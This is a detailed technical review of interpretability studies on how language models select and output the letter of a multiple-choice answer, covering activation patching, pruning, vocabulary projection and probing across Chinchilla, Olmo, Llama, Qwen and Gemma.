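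Replacing the newlines between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference. Neither did removing the introductory sentence, which describes a knowledgeable AI answering questions.

Replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, had a much larger effect. The compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore use some information that applies to any list of letters and some that is specific to A, B, C and D.

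The test with numbers is less informative because Chinchilla did poorly on it, even after the researchers changed the end of the prompt and accepted several forms of each answer, including "one" for 1. The correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. In an informal check, the values at the numbers looked intact but the heads barely attended to them, which suggests that the queries had failed to match the keys.

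The geometry of the queries and keys helps explain these results. In the relabelled prompts, most keys and queries pointed in nearly the same directions as before, but both were shorter, especially with numbers. As the last row of the table above shows, halving the query's length reduces the share of attention on C from 0.95 to 0.71, and halving the keys' length as well reduces it to 0.48. A head's query can therefore match the correct key even though the head attends to it too weakly to determine the answer.

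The researchers also considered whether the heads store the label's position in the whole prompt, such as "the 110th token". This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the attention carried over between prompts of different lengths.

A reply under Nanda's post suggests that such a mixture is normal. A model can use "third in the list", "labelled C" and "has two wrong answers before it" at the same time, and training would do little to separate them if the second option in the data is nearly always B. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an opinion article, cites the months of work and the partial explanation as evidence against this whole line of research. The complaint about the amount of work is fair, but the explanation held when the separators changed, and it weakened mainly with labels that the model had probably seldom seen in that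 order.

### A lookup with an unexplained input

The last stage of Chinchilla's circuit fits the retrieval account well. By the time a correct letter head acts, its query already specifies which label to find, and the head copies that label. Sun and colleagues, who compare these heads with their own decision heads, likewise describe them as a late stage that retrieves the label of an answer the model has already represented. Largely the same components also appeared in the word-fragment test, where the right option is the one that repeats the fragment. The label stage therefore seems to work the same way whether the model identifies the right text from knowledge or by matching words.

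The content gatherers matter more for the main question, but the study covers them in much less detail. They attend to the end of the right option's text, but the researchers did not establish how their queries form or what the option's last tokens contain. Either recall and match or a softmax over separate scores for the options would produce this attention pattern.

Content gatherers sometimes split their attention between the ends of two options. If they pass on information about both, the queries of the correct letter heads might point between two corners, as in the second row of the table. The losing option would then affect the logits even though the last stage is a lookup. But split attention is consistent with both the comparison and the retrieval account. The researchers swapped activations between different questions and did not test what happens when a single losing option becomes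 more plausible.

### The same task in a Llama model

Lieberum and colleagues left open whether other models use the same algorithm. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found a partly similar circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. They removed layers one at a time, starting from the end. Accuracy on knowledge tests fell steadily, while accuracy on MMLU held up until they removed one particular layer, and then it collapsed.

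They then built a smaller model that kept the first 16 layers and one attention head from each of the next two, L16H22 and L17H24. It still scored 66.3% on MMLU. Without L16H22 it scored 24.4%, and without L17H24 it scored 25.6%, both close to guessing. Accuracy on the knowledge tests stayed at about 39% in every case, so the model kept its knowledge but lost the ability to give the letter.

L16H22 collects the content of each option at the newline that ends it. L17H24 then attends from the final position to the newline after the correct option. Bick and colleagues treat L16H22 as a content gatherer and L17H24 as a broader kind of correct letter head. L17H24 fits that category only loosely, because it attends to the end of the option and not to its label. The DeepMind researchers had expected a similar arrangement in Chinchilla, with information about the letter already present at the end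 of the option text, but did not find it.

The smaller model also seems to depend more on a single head, L17H24, than Chinchilla does on any of its heads, where 32 contributed directly to the answer. Pruning may explain some of this difference, because it removed the smaller model's last 14 layers and nearly all the heads in the two layers before them. The removed heads may have included some that could have compensated for L17H24.

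## Swapping activations layer by layer in Olmo, Llama and Qwen

The Chinchilla study used one test and one model that outside researchers could not download. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied the same step, from the chosen option to its letter, in three smaller models with public weights: Olmo 0724 7B Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from Meta and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct from Alibaba. The first version of their paper, from 2024, used older models and gave only two options per question, but they had changed both by the time they presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. Their main experiment goes through a model layer by layer to find where the final position first holds the answer.

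### Twelve versions of every question

The questions came from MMLU, HellaSwag (where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text) and a colour-copying task. The researchers made this task from an existing list of objects and their typical colours by stating the colour in each question, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" They used three items as solved examples and the other 105 as the test. Because the question states the answer, a model that fails is very unlikely to lack the knowledge, so the task separates label binding from the other things that MMLU measures.

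Each question had twelve versions, one for each combination of the correct option's position (first, second, third or fourth) and the label set (A/B/C/D, 1/2/3/4 or Q/Z/R/X). Some experiments added a second set of arbitrary letters, O/E/B/P, which were also used in the Chinchilla study. Most prompts began with three solved examples.

Swapping activations between two versions of a question requires a model that answers both correctly, and many models don't. For the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers tested base and instruction-tuned models from the Olmo and Llama 2 families. Only Olmo 7B SFT and Llama 2 13B Chat reached 70% accuracy on every dataset whether the labels were A/B or C/D, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also swapped activations only on questions that the model got right in both versions. The results therefore describe models that handle the format well, on questions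 they can answer. Those questions probably include few close calls between two options.

### When the answer reaches the final position

The researchers patched the vector at the final position, one layer's output at a time. For the prompt about the white object, for example, the replacement vectors could come from a second version that lists the same four colours with white fourth. The answer is A in the first version and D in the second, so the final scores of A and D show whether a swap has changed the answer.

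A swap after the last layer has to produce D, because only the unembedding step remains. Swapping at the very bottom of the model changes almost nothing, because both prompts end in the same token. The answer must change somewhere in between, so the useful results are where it changes and how abruptly.

In Olmo, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0 to 31, the change came at layer 24. Swapping the outputs of that layer's attention heads and MLP separately showed that the effect came from attention. Swapping one head at a time, on a subset of the HellaSwag questions, traced it to one of the layer's 32 heads.

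The swapped run also suggests that selection in Olmo is over by layer 24, at least for questions that the model answers correctly in every order. The option texts in that run are still those of the first version, with white beside A and a wrong colour beside D, so later layers could restore A by processing those texts again. If they do so, the effect is too weak to stop the model from outputting D.

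This head and L24 H18, the content gatherer in Chinchilla, share a layer number only by coincidence. Olmo's layer 24 is more than three quarters of the way through the model, while layer 24 of Chinchilla's 80 is less than a third of the way. Their roles may still be similar, because both heads strongly influence the answer when researchers replace their output, and in both models other heads write most of the letter afterwards. But the Chinchilla study used path patching to trace which later heads use L24 H18's output, and Wiegreffe and colleagues did not trace this for Olmo's head.

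In the 2024 version, Olmo 7B SFT changed its answer at layer 21, while Llama 2 13B Chat changed gradually as the swap moved from layer 15 to layer 21 of its 40 layers. Only some models therefore have a single decisive layer, perhaps because they use few heads to select the answer.

### Writing the label

In Olmo 7B SFT, the swap took effect at layer 21, but vocabulary projection gave the two letters negligible probability until layer 23, and neither was clearly more probable until about layer 30. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that information in the vector needs a few layers of processing before it appears as a high score for a token.

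When the older models were asked for the colour itself, without a list, the top token had noticeable probability by layer 22 in Olmo and layer 18 in Llama 2. In the listed format, the letters appeared at layer 23 in both. The lead of the first choice over the second was also much smaller for letters than for colours. Giving a letter seems to take extra processing, which would fit a model that first selects "yellow" and then finds its letter. But the comparison uses two different prompts, so it can't show that the model forms the word "yellow" when there is a list.

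The researchers then projected the output of each component of Olmo 0724 separately to see what it adds to the logits. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the chosen label and the others. The MLPs did little to select a label because they raised all the labels by about the same amount, most of all in layer 29. Attention therefore does the selecting, although it has about 67 million parameters per layer and the MLP has about 135 million. This is as expected, since only attention can use information from the tokens that list the options.

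Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer added a noticeable amount to any label. Mostly the same heads separated the labels from one another, though some worked only for particular letters, like the single-letter heads in Chinchilla. The MLPs' role differs between the two models, since Chinchilla's MLPs each favoured one or two letters.

The three solved examples at the start of the prompt mainly affected the size of the scores. With them, the last three layers raised the scores of all the labels, but raised the chosen label's score so much more that it received nearly all the probability. Accuracy was similar without the examples, even though the chosen label didn't gain such a large lead.

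Projections also looked much the same whether the model's answer was right or wrong. On HellaSwag, Olmo 7B SFT's pattern for a correct "A" resembled its pattern for an incorrect "A" more than its pattern for a correct "B", and swapping activations gave the same result. These late layers handle the label the model will output, and they don't seem to mark whether it is correct.

### Labels the model doesn't expect

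When the options were labelled Q/Z/R/X, Olmo and Qwen at first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D. They then switched abruptly to the labels in the prompt, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. O/E/B/P produced the same pattern. With 1/2/3/4, however, Olmo's scores for A, B, C and D stayed negligible at every layer.

The swaps support the projections. When the vector came from a prompt with the labels Q/Z/R/X or O/E/B/P, the new label clearly gained in Olmo only from layer 29, five layers later than in swaps between two orderings of A/B/C/D. The older Olmo model behaved similarly with the labels C and D. Swaps at layers 21 to 29 only closed the gap between "A" and "B", and "C" overtook both at layer 30. Llama 2 13B Chat promoted C and D directly, so the detour does not occur in every model.

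Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that Olmo first predicts the usual answer letters and then switches to those in the prompt. This could explain why some models do worse with unusual labels, since a model that starts to switch in its last few layers has few layers left to finish.

Alternatively, the early letters may reflect only the format, before the model has chosen an answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) followed the four labels through the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on MMLU. It used the tuned lens, a version of vocabulary projection with a trained correction for each layer. The labels A to D usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the model. The leading label then kept changing, with some preference for A, before the model settled on one.

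They tested this by taking the final-position vector from a prompt that asked whether a text was positive or negative and putting it into the same layer of an MMLU run. Pythia still answered with one of the four letters when the swap was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a later one. By the later layers, the vector evidently specifies what kind of answer to give, and the layers after the swap do not correct it.

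On this reading, Olmo recognises a multiple-choice question, raises the scores of A, B, C and D by default, and only later replaces them with the actual labels. Numbered lists would be common enough in training for Olmo to learn a similar default for numbers. If Olmo has instead already chosen the third option, C should score highest of the four letters in the middle layers, even when the labels are Q/Z/R/X. If it has only recognised the format, the highest-scoring letter should have little to do with the correct option.

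Gupta and colleagues describe the second phase as the model reasoning between the options, but their measurements don't establish this. The ranking of the labels at the final position could change because the model is comparing the options, or because several heads are each biased toward a particular letter and act before the answer reaches that position from elsewhere.

### Position at layer 24, label at layer 29

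Another swap suggests what Olmo's vector holds between layers 24 and 29. The researchers kept the correct option in the same place and changed only the labels, which were A/B/C/D in the source prompt and 1/2/3/4 in the target prompt. This time the important layer was 29.

In a footnote, they suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the answer, and layer 29 the token at that position. If the correct option is first in both prompts, the vector stored after layer 24 encodes "first". When it is placed in the numbered prompt, the later layers use it to select the first label, and the model answers "1", as it would have without the swap. The vector stored after layer 29 encodes the letter, so the model answers "A" although the list has no such label. This explanation also covers the original swaps, in which the position differed between the prompts and swapping at layer 24 was enough to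 change the answer.

If this is right, the last stage in Olmo looks up a label by position, much like the "item number" in the Chinchilla study's pseudocode. But the swap results could also mean that layer 24 already writes a letter, which the heads in layer 29 then overwrite with the label they find in the current prompt. A swapped "A" would disappear in that case too, and the early appearance of A/B/C/D in the Q/Z/R/X prompts somewhat supports this explanation. The vector could also hold a mixture of position and letter, as Chinchilla's seems to. Separating these possibilities requires pairs of prompts that differ in both the answer's position and the labels, which *MIB* later used.

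### When the skill appears in training

The colour task also shows when a model learns the format. The researchers tested saved copies of the Olmo 0724 7B base model from different points in its roughly 652,000-step training run. Accuracy was close to chance at 80,000 steps and close to 100% by 100,000 steps. Some of the copies that did well on the colour task still did poorly on the harder datasets.

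The letters' scores kept changing long after accuracy stopped improving. At 100,000 and 200,000 training steps, the correct letter ranked first by only a small margin. Further training widened the margin until the chosen letter took nearly all the probability. Small margins might explain why other researchers could reduce GPT-2's preference for "A" by editing a single vector in its MLPs, since a small change can reorder nearly equal scores.

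Copies of the model saved before the skill appeared could not separate the labels in the projections, so they had no usable ranking to widen. The Chinchilla researchers guessed that the obstacle is that such questions are rare in training data, and results from an earlier Olmo release are consistent with this. Its developers made 0.01% of the training data multiple-choice and saw better results on MMLU questions with the options listed, with accuracy improving at around 500 billion tokens. The jump in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit formed suddenly. Accuracy depends only on which letter ranks first, so a steadily growing signal can produce a jump when it overtakes the model's preference for a fixed letter.

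Even at the end of training, the margins were smaller and more variable on the harder datasets than on the colour task, including on questions that the model answered correctly. This could be because strong wrong options lower the winning option's score, or because the model is less confident in its answer. MMLU and the colour task differ in too many ways to distinguish these explanations.

### What these swaps cannot show

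The two prompts list the same options in different orders, so a swap transfers the model's selection regardless of how the model made it. Olmo could score all four options, or recall "white" and then find it in the list. In both cases, the vector after layer 24 will indicate the fourth position, and the swap will change the answer from A to D. A more informative test would keep "white" first in both prompts and strengthen one wrong option in one of them. If swapping the vector after layer 24 then transferred a smaller lead for A, the vector would contain information about the rejected option.

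Finding the head doesn't show whether the model chooses among the options there either, because swapping the head's output doesn't reveal where it attends or what it reads. The head could resemble Chinchilla's correct letter heads or the decision heads that Sun and colleagues describe, and only a decision head is likely to be where the model makes the choice.

The swaps also cover only the final position. Swaps before layer 24 have no effect, which could mean either that the model has not yet selected an answer or that the selection is stored at the end of the option list. In the second case, a swap at layer 20 would leave the stored selection in place, and the head in layer 24 would read it and write A as usual. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility, and their probes suggest that the winning option is available soon after the model has read the list. The answer reaches the final position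 at layer 24, but the model may have selected it well before then.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* shows that the last stage can reveal little about earlier ones. It applied the Chinchilla study's measure of direct effect to three models of the Llama 3 family, once with the question before the options and once with it after them. When the question comes last, an option's vectors cannot record whether that option is correct. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still scored 91.8% on easy science questions in that arrangement, compared with 98.6% when the question came first. The heads that contributed most to the correct letter were nearly the same in both arrangements, and the top ones came in the same order.

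The post shows that verdicts stored at the end of each option aren't the whole mechanism, since the models also did well when they couldn't have stored such verdicts. Its conclusion that stored verdicts can't be the main mechanism doesn't quite follow. The heads that write the letter may do the same job whether the choice came from stored verdicts or from a query formed later, and the post acknowledges that both circuits might use the same heads. So even if the swaps in Olmo give a clear picture of the last layers, quite different computations could come before them.

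### Newer models

The closest thing to a replication on newer models uses only vocabulary projection. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) projected the final position after every layer in four models, the newest being an August 2025 version of Qwen3-4B. They ranked the four labels at each layer and looked for the layer where the model's eventual choice rose most in the ranking. The table gives the results for QASC, a set of science questions that require combining two facts.

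| Model | Layer with the largest rise | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 27% | 51% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 38% | 56% | 62% |

Before this layer, the projected answer was usually not much better than a guess. The layer was the same or nearly the same on the other three datasets, except that it was layer 23 for Llama on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. It also stayed the same in Qwen and Llama when the questions had three or five options. Each model was tested on only 100 questions per dataset, so differences of a few points in accuracy mean little, but the jumps are too large and regular to be noise.

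The result for Llama agrees well with the pruning experiment by Bick and colleagues, which used an unrelated method and seems to have found the same step. In that experiment, head L17H24 proved essential for giving the right letter. Bick and colleagues number the layers from 0, while Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal number them from 1 in their definitions, so the head should be in the latter's layer 18, where the projected answer jumps.

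The paper calls this layer the point where a model commits to its answer and describes it as a property of the architecture. Both claims go further than the evidence. A projection shows when the label becomes readable as a token at the final position, but in Olmo 7B SFT a swap could already change the answer two layers earlier. The layer mostly stayed the same when the researchers gave Qwen and Llama a short round of further training, but such training rarely reorganises a model, so the location could just as well result from the original training.

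With unusual labels, part of the accuracy gain again came later. With letters or ordinary numbers, Qwen3-4B gained only two points of accuracy on QASC after layer 25. With Roman numerals, it gained 20, rising from 57% to 77%. The largest jump still came at layer 25, so the delay is less dramatic than the switch in Olmo, and the projections did not track whether A, B, C and D came up first. The result does suggest that a newer model also needs its last layers to produce a label it has seldom seen. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that removing the layers after the jump would save computation on ordinary multiple-choice questions but could seriously reduce accuracy when the format changes.

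## Testing whether the model stores the position of the answer

The swaps in Olmo suggested that the final position first holds the answer's place in the list and, only a few layers later, its label. *MIB* tested this kind of idea by writing the supposed algorithm as a small program, changing its variable for the position of the correct option, and checking whether changing the matching part of the model had the same effect. The idea that models number the items they read comes from work on a simpler task, in which a model must track who goes with what.

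### How models link names to attributes

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA 30B short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. The link between Alice and France exists only in this text, so the model must store it in its activations and not in its weights. They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both members. For pair number $k$,

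$$z_{\text{name}} = f_E(\text{name}) + b_E(k), \qquad z_{\text{country}} = f_A(\text{country}) + b_A(k).$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. The researchers estimated the difference between the two countries' tags by averaging over many texts, added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to 97–99%, because the two changes cancel out. Using random vectors instead made almost no difference.

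A binding ID does not record a token's current position in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two names' positions by altering the positional encoding, the answers barely changed. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and binding IDs from one task worked in others. But they also found a question-answering task in which the model linked items in a different way, so multiple-choice questions may not use binding IDs.

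*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that a small set of directions in the activations mainly encodes whether an entity-attribute pair came first, second or third. Changing a vector along these directions changes which attribute the model gives. The paper did not identify the components that write or read this order code. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes another binding subspace, which kept its overall structure when the researchers shuffled the text and which they could still use to steer the output.

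In a list of options, the label would correspond to the name and the option text to the attribute. "A" and "white" would both carry the tag for "first", so a model that has selected "white" could find its label by matching the tag.

### A program with two variables

The hypothesis in *MIB* takes two lines.

```
position = place of the correct option in the list (1 to 4)
answer   = label at that position
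```

The researchers tested whether models store the position of the answer, using the colour-copying questions and ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. They ran Google's Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on both sets, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B only on the colour questions.

They paired each prompt with altered versions of itself to change one variable at a time. One original prompt states that salmon meat is pink and lists gray, black, white and pink under the labels A to D, so the answer is D. The table shows what the model should answer on the original prompt if a swap transfers only the position, or only the label, from the altered prompt.

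| Second prompt | Its own answer | After swapping the position | After swapping the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels A/B/C/D, pink third | C | C | C |
| Labels E/Z/F/L, pink fourth | L | D | L |
| Labels E/Z/F/L, pink third | F | C | F |

If only the order differs, both swaps should produce C. If only the labels differ, the answer stays D whether a position swap succeeds or does nothing. Changing both the order and the labels gives three distinct outcomes: C for a position, F for a label and D for no effect.

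An arithmetic task in the same benchmark shows that a poor choice of pairs can mislead. The researchers looked for a variable that stores the carried 1 when a model adds two-digit numbers. When they chose pairs in which the carry always changed, they appeared to find it at the final position in Llama using swaps. But the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, and the swaps failed completely when they chose pairs at random, so they had probably found the tens digit instead.

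### Finding what to swap

Copying a whole vector brings over everything in it, including the position, the label and much else. The most successful method in *MIB*, distributed alignment search, instead learns a few directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$, at right angles to one another and each of length one, and copies only the part of the vector that lies along them:

$$h' = h_{\text{original}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(u_i \cdot (h_{\text{second}} - h_{\text{original}})\big)\, u_i .$$

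The rest of the original vector stays unchanged. The researchers allowed 16 directions for the position and half of the vector's dimensions for the label, reasoning that a token's identity takes up more dimensions.

The researchers started with random directions. They ran the original prompt with the swap in place, compared the output with the label that the two-line program predicts, and adjusted the directions to make that label more likely. They didn't change the model's own weights. They did this at every layer, for both the label of the correct option and the final position in the prompt, with about 300 training examples for the colours and 9,000 for the science questions. The score is the share of test pairs on which the model outputs exactly the predicted label.

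They left out questions that the model got wrong in any version they used. This matters most for Qwen, which answered every original colour question correctly but only 52% of those with random letters. Its results therefore come from about half of the 50 test questions, those it answered correctly even with random letters.

### Accuracy by model and method

The table gives the accuracy of position swaps in percent, at the best layer and, in brackets, averaged over all layers.

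| What the researchers swapped | Gemma, colours | Llama, colours | Qwen, colours | Gemma, science | Llama, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 77 (44) | 68 (46) | 99 (49) | 74 (43) | 72 (47) |
| Selected dimensions | 84 (63) | 73 (66) | 99 (60) | 80 (63) | 82 (69) |
| Selected principal components | 81 (52) | 74 (53) | 100 (54) | 81 (64) | 83 (72) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 65 (51) | 65 (58) | – | 70 (54) | 67 (55) |
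| Learned directions | 93 (77) | 91 (77) | 100 (78) | 88 (76) | 84 (74) |

Principal components are the directions in which the vectors vary most. The autoencoder features come from a separate network that splits each vector into many parts, only a few of which are active at once.

These scores average over the three kinds of pairs. If each kind counts equally, a swap that does nothing scores about 33%, because it gives the predicted answer whenever only the labels differ. A swap that transfers only the label also scores about 33%, because it gives the predicted answer whenever only the order differs. The whole-vector averages of 43–49% are therefore weak evidence for a stored position, while the best-layer scores of 84–100% are strong evidence.

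The scores for learned directions are harder to interpret because the researchers trained the directions to produce the predicted answer. Qwen's 99%, by contrast, required no fitting. It came from copying the whole vector at the model's best layer, which had almost exactly the effect that copying only the position should have. In Gemma and Llama, the vector seems to contain both the position and other information that affects the answer.

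Label swaps with learned directions reached 94–100% at the best layer and worked at nearly every layer in Gemma. In the early layers, a swap at the correct option's label probably just replaces the identity of "D" with that of "F". This amounts to relabelling the option in the prompt, and the model then answers "F" as it normally would. Successful swaps in these layers therefore don't show that the model has already selected its answer.

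Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that another team later added non-linear steps to the training of the directions, which raised Llama's best score for the position on the colour questions from 91% to 94%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have, so the three-point gain may be due more to the method than to how Llama stores the position.

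### From the label to the final position

According to Wong and colleagues, *MIB* found that order information moves from the correct label to the final position in the middle layers. The layer-by-layer results for Gemma support this, since swapping the order information through learned directions worked at the correct option's label in the middle layers, and then at the final position. The move is an inference from where swaps work at each depth, because the researchers did not trace the attention heads that would carry the information.

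A label comes before its option text, so its vector can record that it is the fourth label but usually not that its option is correct. The researchers chose this label as the place to swap information because they knew which option was right.

In the salmon example, the swap changes the number attached to pink from "fourth" to "third", but the model can still select pink. If the model collects the number of the option it has selected, it now gets "third" and answers "C". On this reading, the model moves an option's number to the final position, and its selection determines which option's number it moves.

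This result is compatible with the content gatherers in Chinchilla, which attend to the end of the correct option's text, although Wong and colleagues contrast the two. *MIB* tested only the label and the final position, so the number could have passed between them through the end of the option text, where a content gatherer would read it.

### Other routes, and longer lists

Position swaps failed in 7–16% of tests on Gemma and Llama even at the best layer, so the models may also find labels in other ways. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) looked for these alternatives in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each test text lists pairs or larger groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question such as "What does Tim love?" A model could find the answer in three ways.

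- By position: Tim is in the fourth group, so the model fetches the food from the fourth group.
- By the linked word, which they call the lexical route: the model fetches the food that is bound to "Tim".
- By a direct pointer, which they call the reflexive route: the model already holds a pointer to the token "tea" and follows it.

To distinguish these three possibilities, the researchers ran the model on a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked about Ann. They then copied the vector at the final position from this run into the run on the original text. If the vector stores the answer's position, the model should answer "jam", the food in the second group of the original. If it stores the linked word "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which is linked to Ann in the original. If it stores a direct pointer to the answer, the model should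 answer "pie".

In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position when the copied position was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position alone explained only about 20% of its answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The researchers modelled the score of group $i$ as a sum of three terms:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\},$$

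where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups picked out by position, linked word and direct pointer. The position term is a bell curve that is widest in the middle of the list, while the other two support a single group each. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, this formula scored about 0.95 against Gemma's actual output. A formula with an exact position and nothing else scored 0.44, below the 0.50 of one that treats all groups alike. When the researchers put up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the very first group.

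To distinguish a direct pointer from the answer itself, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. Copying the vector from just before the model normally retrieves the answer did not make the model output "cod", but copying the vector from one layer later did. The earlier vector evidently held a pointer to a word that the original text did not contain.

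These tasks suggest what to expect from multiple-choice questions, although they are not multiple-choice themselves. Earlier studies found that position explains behaviour well with two or three groups, so it should also do so with four options, as it did in *MIB*. The lexical route can't work for labels, because they come before the text bound to them. When the target comes first in its group, as a label does, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model relies much more on the direct pointer if position is unreliable. *MIB* includes versions of the colour questions with up to ten options but reports results only for four. With ten, a position signal might well be less precise for the options in the middle.

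### A swap into unfamiliar labels

The routes can be told apart in a single example. The first prompt has the usual labels, and its answer is third.

```
This object is brown. What color is this object?
(A) grey
(B) white
(C) brown
(D) black
Answer: (
```

The second prompt has unusual labels, and its answer is first.

```
This object is white. What color is this object?
(Q) white
(Z) grey
(R) black
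(X) brown
Answer: (
```

If a researcher copies the final-position vector from the first prompt into the same layer of the second, the model's answer depends on what the vector encodes.

| Content of the copied vector | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The position "third" | R |
| The finished label "C" | C, which is not in the list |
| The selected option text, "brown" | X |
| A direct pointer to the token "C" | Nothing to find, so Q or no clear answer |
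| No information yet about which option to choose | Q |

An answer of "R" would be surprising because black is wrong in both prompts. If the model first stores a position and later looks up the label, the answer should also depend on the layer where the swap happens, changing from Q in early layers to R in the middle and C near the end.

The example is a slightly stricter test than the pairs in *MIB*, which copy information from randomly lettered prompts into prompts labelled A to D. Some models favour the usual letters before they switch to the ones in the prompt. In such a model, a vector might hold a default "C" when the third option is correct, even if that option's label is F. If the vector is copied into a prompt labelled A to D, the "C" leads to the same answer as the position "third" would. In a prompt labelled Q/Z/R/X, it produces "R" only if later layers can use it to find the third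 label, in which case it works as a position even if it is stored as a letter.

### What a stored position says about the choice

The *MIB* results are good evidence that these models look up the label late, using the answer's place in the list. Like the swaps in Olmo, they don't show whether the model found that place by scoring the options or by recalling an answer and matching it to the list. This is because the paired prompts change only the order or labels of the options, not their wording or the question.

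The scoring could also hide an effect of the options the model didn't choose. A test counts as a success if the model outputs the predicted label, however small that label's lead over the others. The stored position could therefore still be a mixture that reflects how good each option seemed.

A mixture of positions would not prove that the model compares the options, because in long lists the position signal spreads to neighbouring items whatever their content. A better test would keep the correct option third and move one strong wrong option around the list. If the runner-up label moves with the strong wrong option, the stored position probably includes information about how the model scored the options it didn't choose. If the runner-up is always next to the third label, the signal is only spreading to its neighbours.

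## Reading option scores from hidden states with probes

Swapping the stored position of an answer changes which label a model gives, but doesn't show how the model found that position. If a model evaluates options as it reads them, its evaluations should already be present at the option boundaries, the newlines that end the options. Wong and colleagues trained linear probes to find these evaluations, then edited the signals the probes found to see whether the answer changed.

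### A probe for each verdict and a probe for the winner

The experiments used two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy and on a colour-copying task. At the end of each option, a two-way probe predicts whether that option is correct. Three of the four options are wrong, so always predicting "wrong" would be right 75% of the time, and only accuracy well above that is informative.

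A four-way probe predicts which option is the correct one. It has a set of weights for each option and picks the option with the highest result,

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k} \,(w_k \cdot r + b_k),$$

where $r$ is the vector at a single position. The researchers read this probe after the last option and across the answer prefix, "Answer: (".

The correctness of individual options became readable in the middle layers. The probe trained on ARC-Easy also separated right from wrong colours perfectly in middle to late layers. It had not been trained on colour questions, which could have taught it just to spot the repeated word. However, the direction could encode how well an option fits the question, which would also be high for a repeated colour, rather than correctness in a strict sense.

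The wrong answers used in training affect what a probe learns. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, trains its probe on plausible wrong answers that the model itself generated, so the probe can't succeed just by recognising unlikely text. Wong and colleagues used ARC-Easy's own wrong options, so their probe may partly separate plausible answers from implausible ones.

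The probe could identify the winning option immediately after the last option. When the researchers permuted the labels, the probe's predictions just after the list followed the correct option's position. They did not follow the label the model had to produce until near the end of the prompt. This agrees with the swaps in *MIB* and Olmo, and it places the position signal earlier, before the prompt asks for an answer.

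### What a score at the end of option A can contain

The score at the end of option A must be absolute, because the model hasn't yet read the other options. A better option B can therefore affect A's chances only later in the prompt.

Some questions have no absolute scores for a model to store, because whether an option is correct depends on the other options. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* gives the example of a question that lists two hands in rock-paper-scissors and asks which one wins. If the first option is "rock", the model can't judge it until it has read the second. In ARC-Easy and colour questions, a model can judge an option such as "oxygen" or "white" without the alternatives.

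Models can evidently score an answer without seeing a list of options. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared a model's vectors for correct and incorrect programs that attempt the same task, and took the direction in which the two differed most. They then used it to score each candidate program in a separate run. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, picking programs by this score raised the success rate by 21.3% on average compared with taking the model's direct output. *LUMOS* (2026) likewise appends one answer at a time to a question and trains a probe on the last token. In both methods the model sees only one answer per run, so the score can't depend on the other options.

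At later boundaries, a probe might read something other than a judgement of the option's text. Suppose the correct option appears equally often in each of the four positions, and the model has rejected every option so far. Before the model reads the next option's text, the chance that this option is correct is:

| Next label | Chance that its option is correct |
|---|---|
| A | 1/4 |
| B | 1/3 |
| C | 1/2 |
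| D | 1 |

If the model has already accepted an option, the chance that it will accept any later one is zero. A probe at the end of option D could therefore be right every time even if the model never evaluated D's text.

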